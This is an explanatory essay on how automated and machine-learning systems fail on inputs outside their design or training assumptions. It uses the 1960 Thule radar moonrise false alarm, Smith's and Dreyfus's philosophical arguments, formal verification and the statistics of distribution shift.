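# How automated systems fail on inputs outside their training assumptions, and what that means for reliance on them

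## What it means for a situation to fall outside a system's assumptions

An automated system turns information into a judgement or an action without a person working out each case, as when a spam filter sorts mail or an autopilot holds a course. Such a system works only under certain conditions, some of which its builders write down. Others stay unwritten, often because nobody thinks of them until one fails. Engineers and computer scientists have studied such failures for decades, and they often cite the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when a new American radar station in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack.

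### The moonrise at Thule

The station, at Thule on Greenland's west coast, was the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the US Air Force built to get at least fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. The station had begun operating only on 1 October. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Defense Command study, four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, swept two thin fans of radar energy across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Anything that crossed a fan sent back an echo, which gave the object's direction, elevation, distance, course and speed. A ballistic missile follows a fixed arc, so a computer could estimate its path from a few such readings and predict roughly where the warhead would land.

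On 5 October the moon rose in line with the beams. At NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado Springs, the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray, the first report showed something crossing the lower fan, and a report from the upper fan followed twenty minutes later. A missile would have taken 33 to 46 minutes to make the whole trip from the Soviet Union.

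A radar measures distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon, 384,400 kilometres away, takes a little over two and a half seconds to return, and by then a radar of this type has sent more pulses. The training text *Ambiguous Returns* explains that the timer restarts with every pulse, so a very late echo shows up at a false distance. Something like this is probably how the moon passed for a missile at Thule.

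The designers had considered natural false targets, but apparently not the moon. The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. Gene McManus, a technician at Thule, recalls in a memoir (McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*) that the engineers had apparently not considered that such powerful beams would reach the moon and return to such sensitive receivers. That information was within their reach. *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000) recounts that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to design BMEWS, used its own Millstone Hill radar for pioneering experiments in detecting the moon. A spending ceiling also contributed by delaying the tracking radars in the original plan, which would have lowered the rate of false alarms. Builders started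 on Thule's first one only that October.

Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues write in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Pentagon, that NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impact points. Ray gives the same reason. According to a press article in the files of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the officers on duty also doubted the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made it an odd day to attack the United States. Neither declassified account of the alarm mentions him, so it is hard to tell how much his visit mattered at the time. Stone and Banner write that an Air Force captain at Thule also switched off the transmitter for the sector in question and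 found that the echoes stopped. But they date the alarm to 6 September, before the station opened according to Ray's chronology.

Popular versions go much further than this. Fryklund (1962) wrote in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report for the Washington Star, that the moon produced a false signal of one missile. Time, describing a television re-enactment during the Kennedy years, gave the number as more than a hundred objects, and Commonplace Facts (2025) gives it as nearly a thousand missiles. The popular book *Moths to the Flame* describes more missiles than the Soviet Union owned, an iceberg that has cut the station's cable, and visitors watching from deep under Cheyenne Mountain, although NORAD's command centre was then in a three-storey building at an air base. The computer scientist Alan Borning, in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), and David Wright of the Union of Concerned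 Scientists, in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), both write that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The declassified accounts give no missile count or percentage, and level five was a step on a scale, not a probability. The official version, in which officers soon dismissed a top-level alarm that gave no impact points, is more trustworthy.

Stone and Banner write that the contractor, RCA, first proposed a test that removed most of the moon alarms but not all of them. A member of a Lincoln Laboratory team then saw that changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds would remove the rest. The signal takes longer than that to travel to the moon and back, so a moon echo would always return on a frequency the receiver had already left. (McManus credits RCA's engineers with the frequency-changing device.) This fixed only the moon alarms. Electrical interference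 from vehicles near the antennas set off more false reports. Satellites and their fragments, which crossed both fans, then caused others and required a separate modification in July 1961.

### Bugs and broken assumptions

A *design assumption* is something a system's builders took to be true of the situations it would meet, whether or not they wrote it down. BMEWS planners stated that Soviet missiles would take the shortest route, over the North Pole. The design also relied on the assumption that nothing beyond the earth's neighbourhood would return an echo strong enough to matter, which nobody stated, as far as the record shows.

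A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. With these two terms we can separate two failures that look much alike from outside. In an ordinary bug, the program departs from its specification. Borning's example is the software fault that delayed the first space shuttle launch. Programmers had patched an earlier timing error, and the patch left a 1 in 67 chance that the on-board computers would start up out of step with one another. With a broken assumption, the program does what its specification calls for, but the world differs from what the specification's writers assumed. The computer for the Gemini V spacecraft carried out its instructions correctly, yet the crew splashed down a hundred miles from the intended spot because, on Borning's account, a programmer had implicitly ignored the earth's motion around the sun.

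The distinction matters in practice because it affects how people look for errors. Anyone with the specification can look for bugs by comparing the program with it, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the two agree. Such a proof doesn't help when an assumption is wrong. In a shorter version of the same essay, Borning points out that a "proof of correctness" shows only that one formal description matches another, and suggests "proof of relative consistency" as a better name. Proving that the Thule system met its specification would have changed nothing, because no one had thought of the moon when writing it. (The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used the same moonrise in a broader argument about computer models.) Borning calls errors in the specification perhaps the most pernicious, since the specification sets out how a system connects with the outside world, and nobody can foresee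 every circumstance a complex system will face.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from a system's assumptions or from another fault, such as a bug or overload. In 1979 operators shut down five nuclear reactors after someone found an error in a program that predicted how well they would survive earthquakes. One routine added numbers with their plus and minus signs when it should have ignored the signs. This was a bug if the specification said to ignore them, but if it said only to add the numbers, the program did as specified and the specification was wrong. Borning classifies the case as a faulty specification. In the Thule case, according to McManus's memoir, the angles and speeds of the moon echoes did not fit the pattern of a real threat, and there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computers. If he is right, part of the failure was overload, though it was caused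 by an object the designers had not allowed for.

A broken part is a different kind of failure. On 3 June 1980, warning screens at the Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The command's link to NORAD carried constant test messages in the same format as real warnings, with a zero in the field for missiles detected. A failed chip had begun to fill that field with random digits. The equipment had stopped working as built, although Borning also faults the designers for leaving out standard error checks.

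Sometimes investigators cannot determine which kind of failure occurred. Borning attributes a false alert in November 1979 to human error with a test tape. But according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), simulated attack data passed "inexplicably" from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

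### Systems that learn from examples

Engineers wrote the rules for BMEWS, but many present-day systems get their rules by adjusting themselves until they fit a large set of examples. Their assumptions come from what those examples contain. The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of the cases from which the examples were drawn. An *out-of-distribution input* is one of a kind that was absent or almost absent from that distribution. Suppose that engineers in 1960 had been able to train such a system for Thule, using test missiles, meteors and the northern lights. The moon would have been an out-of-distribution input on the fourth or fifth day of service. The system would have assumed that the moon returns no echo because of a gap in its data, even though nobody had written that assumption into the code.

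*Distribution shift* is the wider term for any difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. If *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer, the training data reflect a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each pair occurs. This distribution can change in three basic ways.

The inputs may change while the right answer for any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a car park's number-plate reader is trained on daytime photographs, and then the car park starts to open at night. P(*x*) has changed because dark photographs are now common, but P(*y* given *x*) has not, since a photograph of a particular plate still shows the same number.

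In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, P(*y*), changes, but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. For example, a spam filter might catch 90 percent of spam and wrongly flag 10 percent of legitimate mail. At an address where half the mail is spam, 90 percent of the messages it flags are spam. At another address, spam and legitimate mail might each look the same as at the first, but only one message in twenty is spam. Out of 1,000 messages there, the same filter flags 45 of the 50 that are spam and 95 of the 950 that are not, so fewer than a third of the flagged messages are spam.

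The correct answer to the same input can also change, which researchers call concept shift. For example, a navigation program has learned the quickest route from a house to an office at eight in the morning. If the city then makes a street on that route one-way in the opposite direction, the same request has a different correct answer.

As the last example shows, a situation can fall outside a system's assumptions without looking unusual. The driver's request looks just like past requests, so comparing it with them would not reveal that the answer is out of date.

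A system can still read an unfamiliar input correctly if what is new about the input doesn't affect anything the system depends on. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began to test a weapon that travelled part of the way in orbit and could approach from directions BMEWS did not cover. Wainstein and colleagues describe another American system of the period, which bounced radio signals between the upper atmosphere and the ground and picked up the disturbance that a rocket makes as it climbs. In 1966 and 1967 it detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, including all ten launches of the new weapon in 1967. The method depended only on a rocket under power disturbing the upper atmosphere, and the new weapon still did this despite its different route.

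### Silent failure and reliance

A *silent failure* is a wrong output that carries no sign that anything is wrong. Borning observes that computer systems typically give no indication when they have passed the limits of their capabilities. Thule's false alarm was only partly silent, because the missing impact points gave the officers a clue. McManus describes control rooms at the station where green, yellow and red lights showed the condition of each component. Such lights can show that a part has failed, but not that a fully working radar has picked up the moon. After the repair, the frequency changes left the receivers slightly out of tune, and the lights routinely turned yellow even though the moon no longer set off false alarms. An attack along a route BMEWS did not cover would have been a purer case of silent failure, because the screen would have been empty, just as it was when there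 was no attack.

Some systems attach a level of confidence to each answer. *Calibration* is the agreement between that stated confidence and how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A well-calibrated warning system that reports attacks with 99.9 percent certainty should be wrong about once in a thousand such reports. No Soviet missile attack ever came, so if BMEWS did issue that figure, every report that carried it was wrong.

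*Reliance* means letting a system's output determine what one does. It is often sensible and usually the reason for having the system. Wainstein and colleagues record that the fifteen minutes of warning from BMEWS became the standard for bombers on ground alert, whose crews had to be able to take off before missiles arrived. *Overreliance* is acting on a system's output when it is wrong and the user could have known or checked. Someone who acts on a wrong output that nobody could have checked has been unlucky, which is a different problem with different remedies. At NORAD in 1960, the evidence against the alarm was on the displays, and the officers used it. If they had ignored it, perhaps through automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself), that would have been overreliance.

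## Philosophical arguments that every program rests on an incomplete model

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that more care from the designers of the Thule radar, who had not accounted for the moon, would not have been enough. He argued that any program works from a simplified picture of the world, and that sooner or later something missing from the picture will matter. Smith (1985) presented this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* to a congress of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest, when the United States was planning a missile defence that would need at least ten million lines of code.

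Smith criticized program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. The US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it, and General Electric hoped to use it on the programs in its washing machines. Smith argued that people could not feel safer even if every program in an automatic launch system had such a proof.

### Models leave things out and actions do not

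Smith argues that before people write a program, they form a model of the problem, meaning a limited way of conceiving of some part of the world. A program that controls a patient's drugs might treat the rate of absorption as a number proportional to body weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. The program then works only with the quantities in the model.

A model has to leave things out to be useful. A hospital blueprint shows the beams but not the arrangement of proteins in the wood, and nobody could build from one that showed both. Adding detail would make the model less incomplete, but the world is so rich that no model could include all of it.

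Actions, however, take place in the whole world. The drug goes into a real patient, with all the characteristics that the model ignores. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that detects vehicles by their metal. Bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger it. He also once saw a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because the timing assumed faster vehicles. The effects of a computer's actions therefore depend on things outside its model, and nothing inside the model can show whether those things matter.

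### What a correctness proof proves

Smith draws the model between the computer and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model, but no theory of how a model corresponds to the world.

Smith's diagram places the model between the computer and the real world, and a specification and a program both belong on the computer's side. For a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to each shop over the shortest total distance, while the program would give the turns to take. Smith wanted to call a proof that the two agree "relative consistency", as Borning did after him. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call it correctness.

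Such a proof can hold even when the specification doesn't match what its writer meant. Smith imagines a program that splits a number into factors. Given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, and it will return 1 and C for every other number too. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, the next version could return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. Smith still thought the exercise useful, because people who attempt a proof have to spell out their model and often notice such mistakes.

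The model may also fail to fit the world, as Smith illustrates with a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer asks a supplier for an appliance that stays between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, uses no more than 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, as might a refrigerator that weighs over a ton or one that fires projectiles when the door opens. The buyer can add clauses against all of these, but the contract can also exclude good refrigerators. If a customer puts a running toaster inside or pulls out the plug, the temperature leaves the permitted range although the appliance is sound. The buyer would also have to describe proper use, which means modelling the kitchen and the customer. Ordinary contracts work because the people who read them have common sense. Smith counts the Thule alarm as another case of a model that didn't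 fit the world.

One might hope to find the missing pieces by running a simulation. Smith replies that a simulation is itself built from a model, so it tests only the left-hand relationship. If the designers forgot the moon when they wrote the warning program, they would probably forget it when they wrote the simulated sky. (This is less true of a simulation that replays recordings of real radar echoes, but even that can contain only what happened while the recorder was on.)

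### Requirements that people can state exactly

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin objects that not every specification is a model in Smith's sense. A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real one in some ways and not others, so we can ask how closely it matches. A specification is a set of statements, and a statement can omit things without being inaccurate. "The jacket is red" is true or false whether or not the speaker mentions the size. Similarly, a count of five oranges in a bowl can be exactly right even though it ignores almost everything else about them.

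Ladkin adds an argument adapted from George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas in their minds, which resemble outside things. Berkeley asked how anyone could then know that the ideas resemble the things. Ladkin argues similarly that if designers had access to the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. They sometimes can, so they must have some more direct access, and in some cases they can write what they know straight into the specification.

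Ladkin is right about mathematical tasks, as Smith's own factoring example shows. Its specification can be fully repaired by requiring that, for any whole number C above 1, the program either return two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is C or report that C is prime. Smith would probably have agreed. He exempted mathematics from his worry because its subject matter more or less consists of models. Ladkin in turn accepts that nobody can precisely establish how well a drug dispenser or a missile warning network matches the intentions behind it. They differ mainly over how many systems resemble the factoring program.

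For systems that include machinery and people, Ladkin suggests attaching conditions to specifications. For example, one might prove that the program does its job unless the hardware has failed, or that the system is safe if the pilots follow the manual. These statements are rigorous, but someone has to think of each condition before writing it down, and in the Thule case apparently nobody had thought of the moon.

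### Where verified programs fail

Smith's argument suggests that programs with proofs will fail mostly where their assumptions are false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three programs that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data consistent across several machines. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although the team looked for bugs there for more than eight months. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. One program, Chapar, used an algorithm that assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old message could overwrite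 newer data.

Smith was right about where to look, at least in these three research prototypes. But the study also offers evidence in favour of verification. When Fonseca and colleagues examined known bugs in mature, unverified systems of the same kind, they found many in the protocols themselves. Smith's supporting point about program size is also out of date. In 1985 verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, while the three systems in this study have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each. By 2026 AI agents could do much of the work. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes agents that produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real software projects, with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

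Writing the right specification remains hard, and it matters more now that AI writes a lot of code that people barely read. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. In his example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required that every element in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification never requires the result to include the common elements. An automated check found the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

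Asking the user can help. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks which output is right. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. But if every candidate program leaves out the same thing, there is no disagreement to prompt a question about it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) adds that a specification can agree with a reference version and pass a finite set of tests, yet still not match the plain-language requirement.

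Smith's argument holds only as the claim that no proof can rule out the possibility that something outside the model will matter. It doesn't follow that a given system is unreliable, and the argument gives no estimate of how often one will fail. Smith himself lists areas where models work fairly well, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport.

He extends the argument to people, who also reason with partial models. A plan that gives a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should worry us, he says, for much the same reasons as one that leaves the decision to a computer. He suggests slowing the weapons down. He also notes that societies expect people to be reliable, which is different from being provably correct, and may punish a soldier who follows an order blindly. The argument therefore cannot show whether a program or a person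 should do a particular job, because that requires knowing how often each fails at it.

### Dreyfus on deciding what is relevant

The refrigerator contract relied on common sense to fill its gaps. In the 1960s, many AI researchers expected to write down common sense as facts and rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this could not work, because the hard part is deciding which facts are relevant.

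Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, discusses a sentence that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used to argue against machine translation: "The box was in the pen." In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, "pen" means a playpen, and readers see this at once because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could do the same, since people know, in a sense, infinitely many such facts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed giving programs enough common-sense physics to recognize that a box would not fit in a fountain pen.

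Dreyfus thought that both had missed the difficulty. He accepted that a machine might one day store a vast number of facts and derive more from them. But if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be inside a fountain pen. The new situation changes how much the usual sizes of boxes and pens matter, even though the sizes themselves are the same.

A programmer might then try to have the computer recognise the situation first, using features such as who is present, what they are wearing, the temperature or the number of insects in the room. Any of these could matter in some situation, so the computer needs a way to choose among them, and that choice depends on a wider situation. For example, it can treat clothes as usually more important than insects only if it has already recognised a social occasion, which raises the same problem again. Either this series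 of wider situations never ends, or it ends in some ultimate background, roughly the human way of life, that people take for granted and nobody has managed to list.

In a lecture, Dreyfus (1998) gave an example about a birthday present. Janet plans to give Jack a kite, but he has one already and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that the new kite is the one that will go back. A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing. This is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a person can have too many marbles. (AI researchers already knew a related difficulty, the frame problem, which *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes as how to deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged.)

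A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Dreyfus's list of AI's disappointments was losing its relevance and that his general argument mattered more. That judgement has proved sound. Dreyfus wrote that further progress towards a machine that could take dictation was unlikely, and such machines are now common. Current language models can also interpret the box and the pen in both settings. These successes refute Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program. They are weaker evidence against Dreyfus's argument about facts and rules, because nobody achieved them by completing a list of those facts and rules.

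### From written rules to learning

Dreyfus himself had mentioned a possible way out. Babies start with a few built-in responses, to smiles for instance, and learn the rest, so a programmer might give a computer some initial reflexes and let it learn. But he cautioned that no AI research of the time was taking this approach, and that it did not explain how a child gets from fixed responses to an adult's flexible sense of a situation.

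In an essay for the journal Daedalus, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two rival schools from the early days of computing. One used logic to manipulate symbols that stood for things in the world, and the other used statistics and learning to imitate the brain. The second school produced neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connections change in strength during training. The programmer supplies examples for this training and doesn't need a theory of the subject.

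In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argued that the old difficulty would return in a new form. A trained network should treat new cases as it treated earlier ones of the same type, but they ask, "What counts as the same type?" They retell what they call a legend about an army network that learned to spot tanks among trees. It succeeded on photographs it had not trained on, then failed completely on a new set. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Whether or not this happened, the logical point holds, because the examples fitted both a rule about tanks and a rule about shadows. They add that two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones.

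They concluded that a network would need the size, structure and social upbringing of a human brain to share people's sense of what is similar. This looks too strong in 2026, because language models have acquired much of that sense from text, without anything like a human childhood. But the question about types still applies to them. A rule-based program's assumptions were incomplete, but an engineer could read the ones that someone had written down. A network's assumptions are spread across its connection strengths, and its builders may discover them only when it fails on a new case.

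### Reckoning and judgment

In a 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith returned to the subject and granted that learning systems capture much more of the world's detail than the old rules did, but he thought they still lacked something important. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, he called the kind of calculation that computers excel at "reckoning" and defined "judgment" as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation.

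Lucy Keer recounts the book's best-known illustration in Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps in another stick just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith complains that it has no means of understanding that anything is different. It cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick that the user meant.

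The computer could check a serial number, but a careful trickster could forge it, and a good enough copy would fool a person too. According to Smith, a person differs from the computer because a person who learns of the swap understands that the file is in the wrong hands and that the earlier belief was mistaken. Smith calls this deferring to the world. When a representation and the world disagree, a system with judgment knows that the world takes precedence. He also thinks that the system must care about the difference.

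Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long written about whether machines understand, defended this view in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), at a symposium in Smith's memory. She acknowledges that AI has won gold medals in mathematics competitions, written complex code and predicted the structure of proteins, but she counts all of this as reckoning. Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to wrestle with how to build judgment, and Mitchell says this "remains true today". She borrows an image from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world, goes through a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell argues that an AI system cannot reliably deal with what lies behind that door, however much data goes into it.

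Researchers can test her claim about whether AI copes with unfamiliar situations. She offers her other claim, that language models have no self for which anything is at stake, as her own view and proposes no test for it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position on the ground that a model's "judgment" is only a distribution over possible next words. That describes the form of the output, but not how often such a system would notice a swapped stick.

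Several readers of Smith have found his concept of judgment unclear. Keer, who is sympathetic, could not tell when Smith was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was pointing towards a theory not yet developed. Smith also uses the word for anything from recognising an object as an object to wisdom and even virtue. The review essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* finds that Smith does not explain how to tell tasks that need judgment from tasks that need only reckoning. This omission is serious because one of his two main fears was that people would use reckoning systems for work that requires judgment. Elliott Hauser, in a review that shares the title of Smith's book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted more about humans who lack judgment, since racism and sexism existed in people long before they appeared in algorithms.

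The part about deferring to the world is easier to test than the rest. A tester can give a system a false description, let it find contrary evidence, and see which it acts on. No comparable test exists for whether the system cares. For someone deciding whether to rely on it, whether it defers probably matters more, although Smith could answer that a system that doesn't care will sooner or later stop checking its descriptions against the world.

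### Mathematical proofs and software agents

Smith exempts mathematics from his argument, so AI's achievements there do not count against it. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, but the theorem is not about the physical world.

However, the computer that checks a proof is part of the physical world. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to accept a short, bogus proof of the same theorem. In one extreme case, Lean's logical definition of a text-cutting function gave an empty string, while the compiled version gave the whole text. Using both, one could prove that an empty string was not empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The core of the checker was sound, and a standard command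 showed that the bogus proof depended on compiled code. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

Software agents are a better test of Smith's views. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, by acting, looking at the result and trying again. Smith described this kind of feedback in 1985, using the example of a robot arm that checks with cameras and force sensors whether a wheel is where its model places it. An agent that reads an error message and rewrites the faulty code is giving up a description because the facts contradict it, which is, at least in its behaviour, a modest form of deferring to the world. But those facts often come from tests that are themselves based on somebody's model.

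A team of ten AI agents recently rebuilt zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the new version passed the test suite and came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the tests were still needed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes how another AI agent attacked the new version. The blogger had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know about the proofs. The agent ran the program about 105 million times in some 19 hours, largely on damaged or malicious files, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

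It did find two faults in places the proofs did not cover. One was in the software that runs every Lean program, and the other was in the part that opens archives, which the first team of agents had written without proving anything about it. A 156-byte file could have a header that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file, but the new one used the stated size without checking it, much like the computer with the swapped stick. Human programmers make the same mistake, and an AI agent exposed this fault by trying the program on a real file, so it is weak evidence that AI lacks something people have.

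## What the mathematics of machine learning guarantees, and under which conditions

Nobody can prove that a trained network tells cats from dogs correctly, because nobody has managed to write a specification for that task. The network's builders instead test it on examples with known answers and use statistical learning theory to work out how far to trust the score.

### The guarantee behind a test score

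Suppose that a model gets 3 percent of its test cases wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over an unlimited number of cases from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart the two figures are likely to be. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives it in this form: for *n* independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true average by more than *t* is at most 2exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this chance equal to *d* and solving for *t* gives

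*t* = √( ln(2/*d*) / (2*n*) )

The measured error therefore lies within *t* of the true error with probability at least 1 − *d*. For 10,000 test cases and *d* = 0.05, *t* is about 1.4 percentage points, so the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true error is between 1.6 and 4.4 percent. Halving *t* requires four times as many test cases.

The formula does not depend on the model's size or subject, so it applies equally to a spam filter and a tumour detector. But the engineers must choose the model before the test. If they try 1,000 models on the same cases and keep the best, they must replace ln(2/*d*) with ln(2000/*d*), which widens the margin to 2.3 points. The cases in use must also come from the same distribution as the test cases. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold when the setting changes,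 so the standard guarantee fails.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error. If a situation arises once in 100,000 cases and the model always fails in it, those failures add 0.001 percentage points to the true error, far too little for a test of 10,000 cases to detect. The chance that such a test includes the situation at all is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5 percent. Yet if people use the system a million times a day, the situation will arise about ten times a day. A test would need about 300,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, and a single occurrence would still be little evidence of how often the model fails in it.

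The gap can be much larger if the situation is more common in use than in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Suppose that snow appears in one test case in 100,000 but on half of the owner's trips, and that one car never fails while another fails only in snow, but always fails there. A test of 10,000 cases has a more than 90 percent chance of containing no snow, in which case both cars get the same result. The tester must then give both the same estimated failure rate, although their true rates for this owner are 0 and 50 percent, so the estimate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for at least one of them.

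Srivastava proves a general version. Let ε be how often the situation occurs in testing, δ how often it occurs in use, and *L* the difference it makes to the model's error rate. Then, in the worst case, any method of estimating the error rate in use from *n* test cases is off by at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*n* on average. In the snow example, this is about 11 percentage points. The result applies to testers who don't choose their test cases, and not to a tester who thinks of snow and drives the car somewhere snowy.

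### Error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still guarantee when the distribution changes. One of their examples is a spam filter that engineers train on the mail of current users and then give to a new user. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the engineers collect more mail, their bound is

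new error ≤ old error + ½*D* + λ

The old error is the filter's error on current users' mail, which the engineers can measure with an ordinary test.

*D* is the divergence between the old mail and the new. Any two rules that the learning method could have produced disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½*D*. Counting disagreements doesn't require the right answers, so the engineers can estimate *D* without labels. In practice, they can train another classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If that classifier does little better than chance, the divergence is small.

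The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, summed over the old and new settings, that any single rule could achieve. Measuring it requires labels from the new setting, because counting a rule's mistakes on the new user's mail depends on knowing which messages that user considers spam.

The proof compares the filter with the rule that achieves λ, called the best joint rule. On the new mail, the filter's error is at most the best joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. This rate is at most ½*D* higher than on the old mail. The two can disagree on a message only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the old mail is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

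The unmeasurable term, λ, can matter most. Suppose newsletters make up a fifth of everyone's mail, and current users consider them spam but the new user wants them. The messages are the same, so *D* is zero. But whatever a rule does with a newsletter is wrong for either the current users or the new one, so λ is at least 20 percent. A filter with a 2 percent error for current users could have a 22 percent error for the new one, and the unlabelled mail would show no change. This is a pure concept shift, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that detecting one requires new labelled data. For the same reason, engineers who make the two sets of data look more alike may gain nothing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that reducing the divergence can be insufficient when no rule does well in both settings.

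The bound can also be too loose to be useful. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes λ as usually intractable to compute and the bound as very conservative in many cases. For the number-plate reader that moves from daytime to night-time photographs, a flexible enough network could produce two rules that agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night-time one. Then ½*D* is 1, and the bound allows any error up to 100 percent, even if the reader works well at night.

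### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network gives high-confidence predictions on inputs far from anything in its training data.

Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that stretches to infinity, where it stays. From then on, the score for each class changes at a constant rate, so the class with the fastest-rising score moves further and further ahead.

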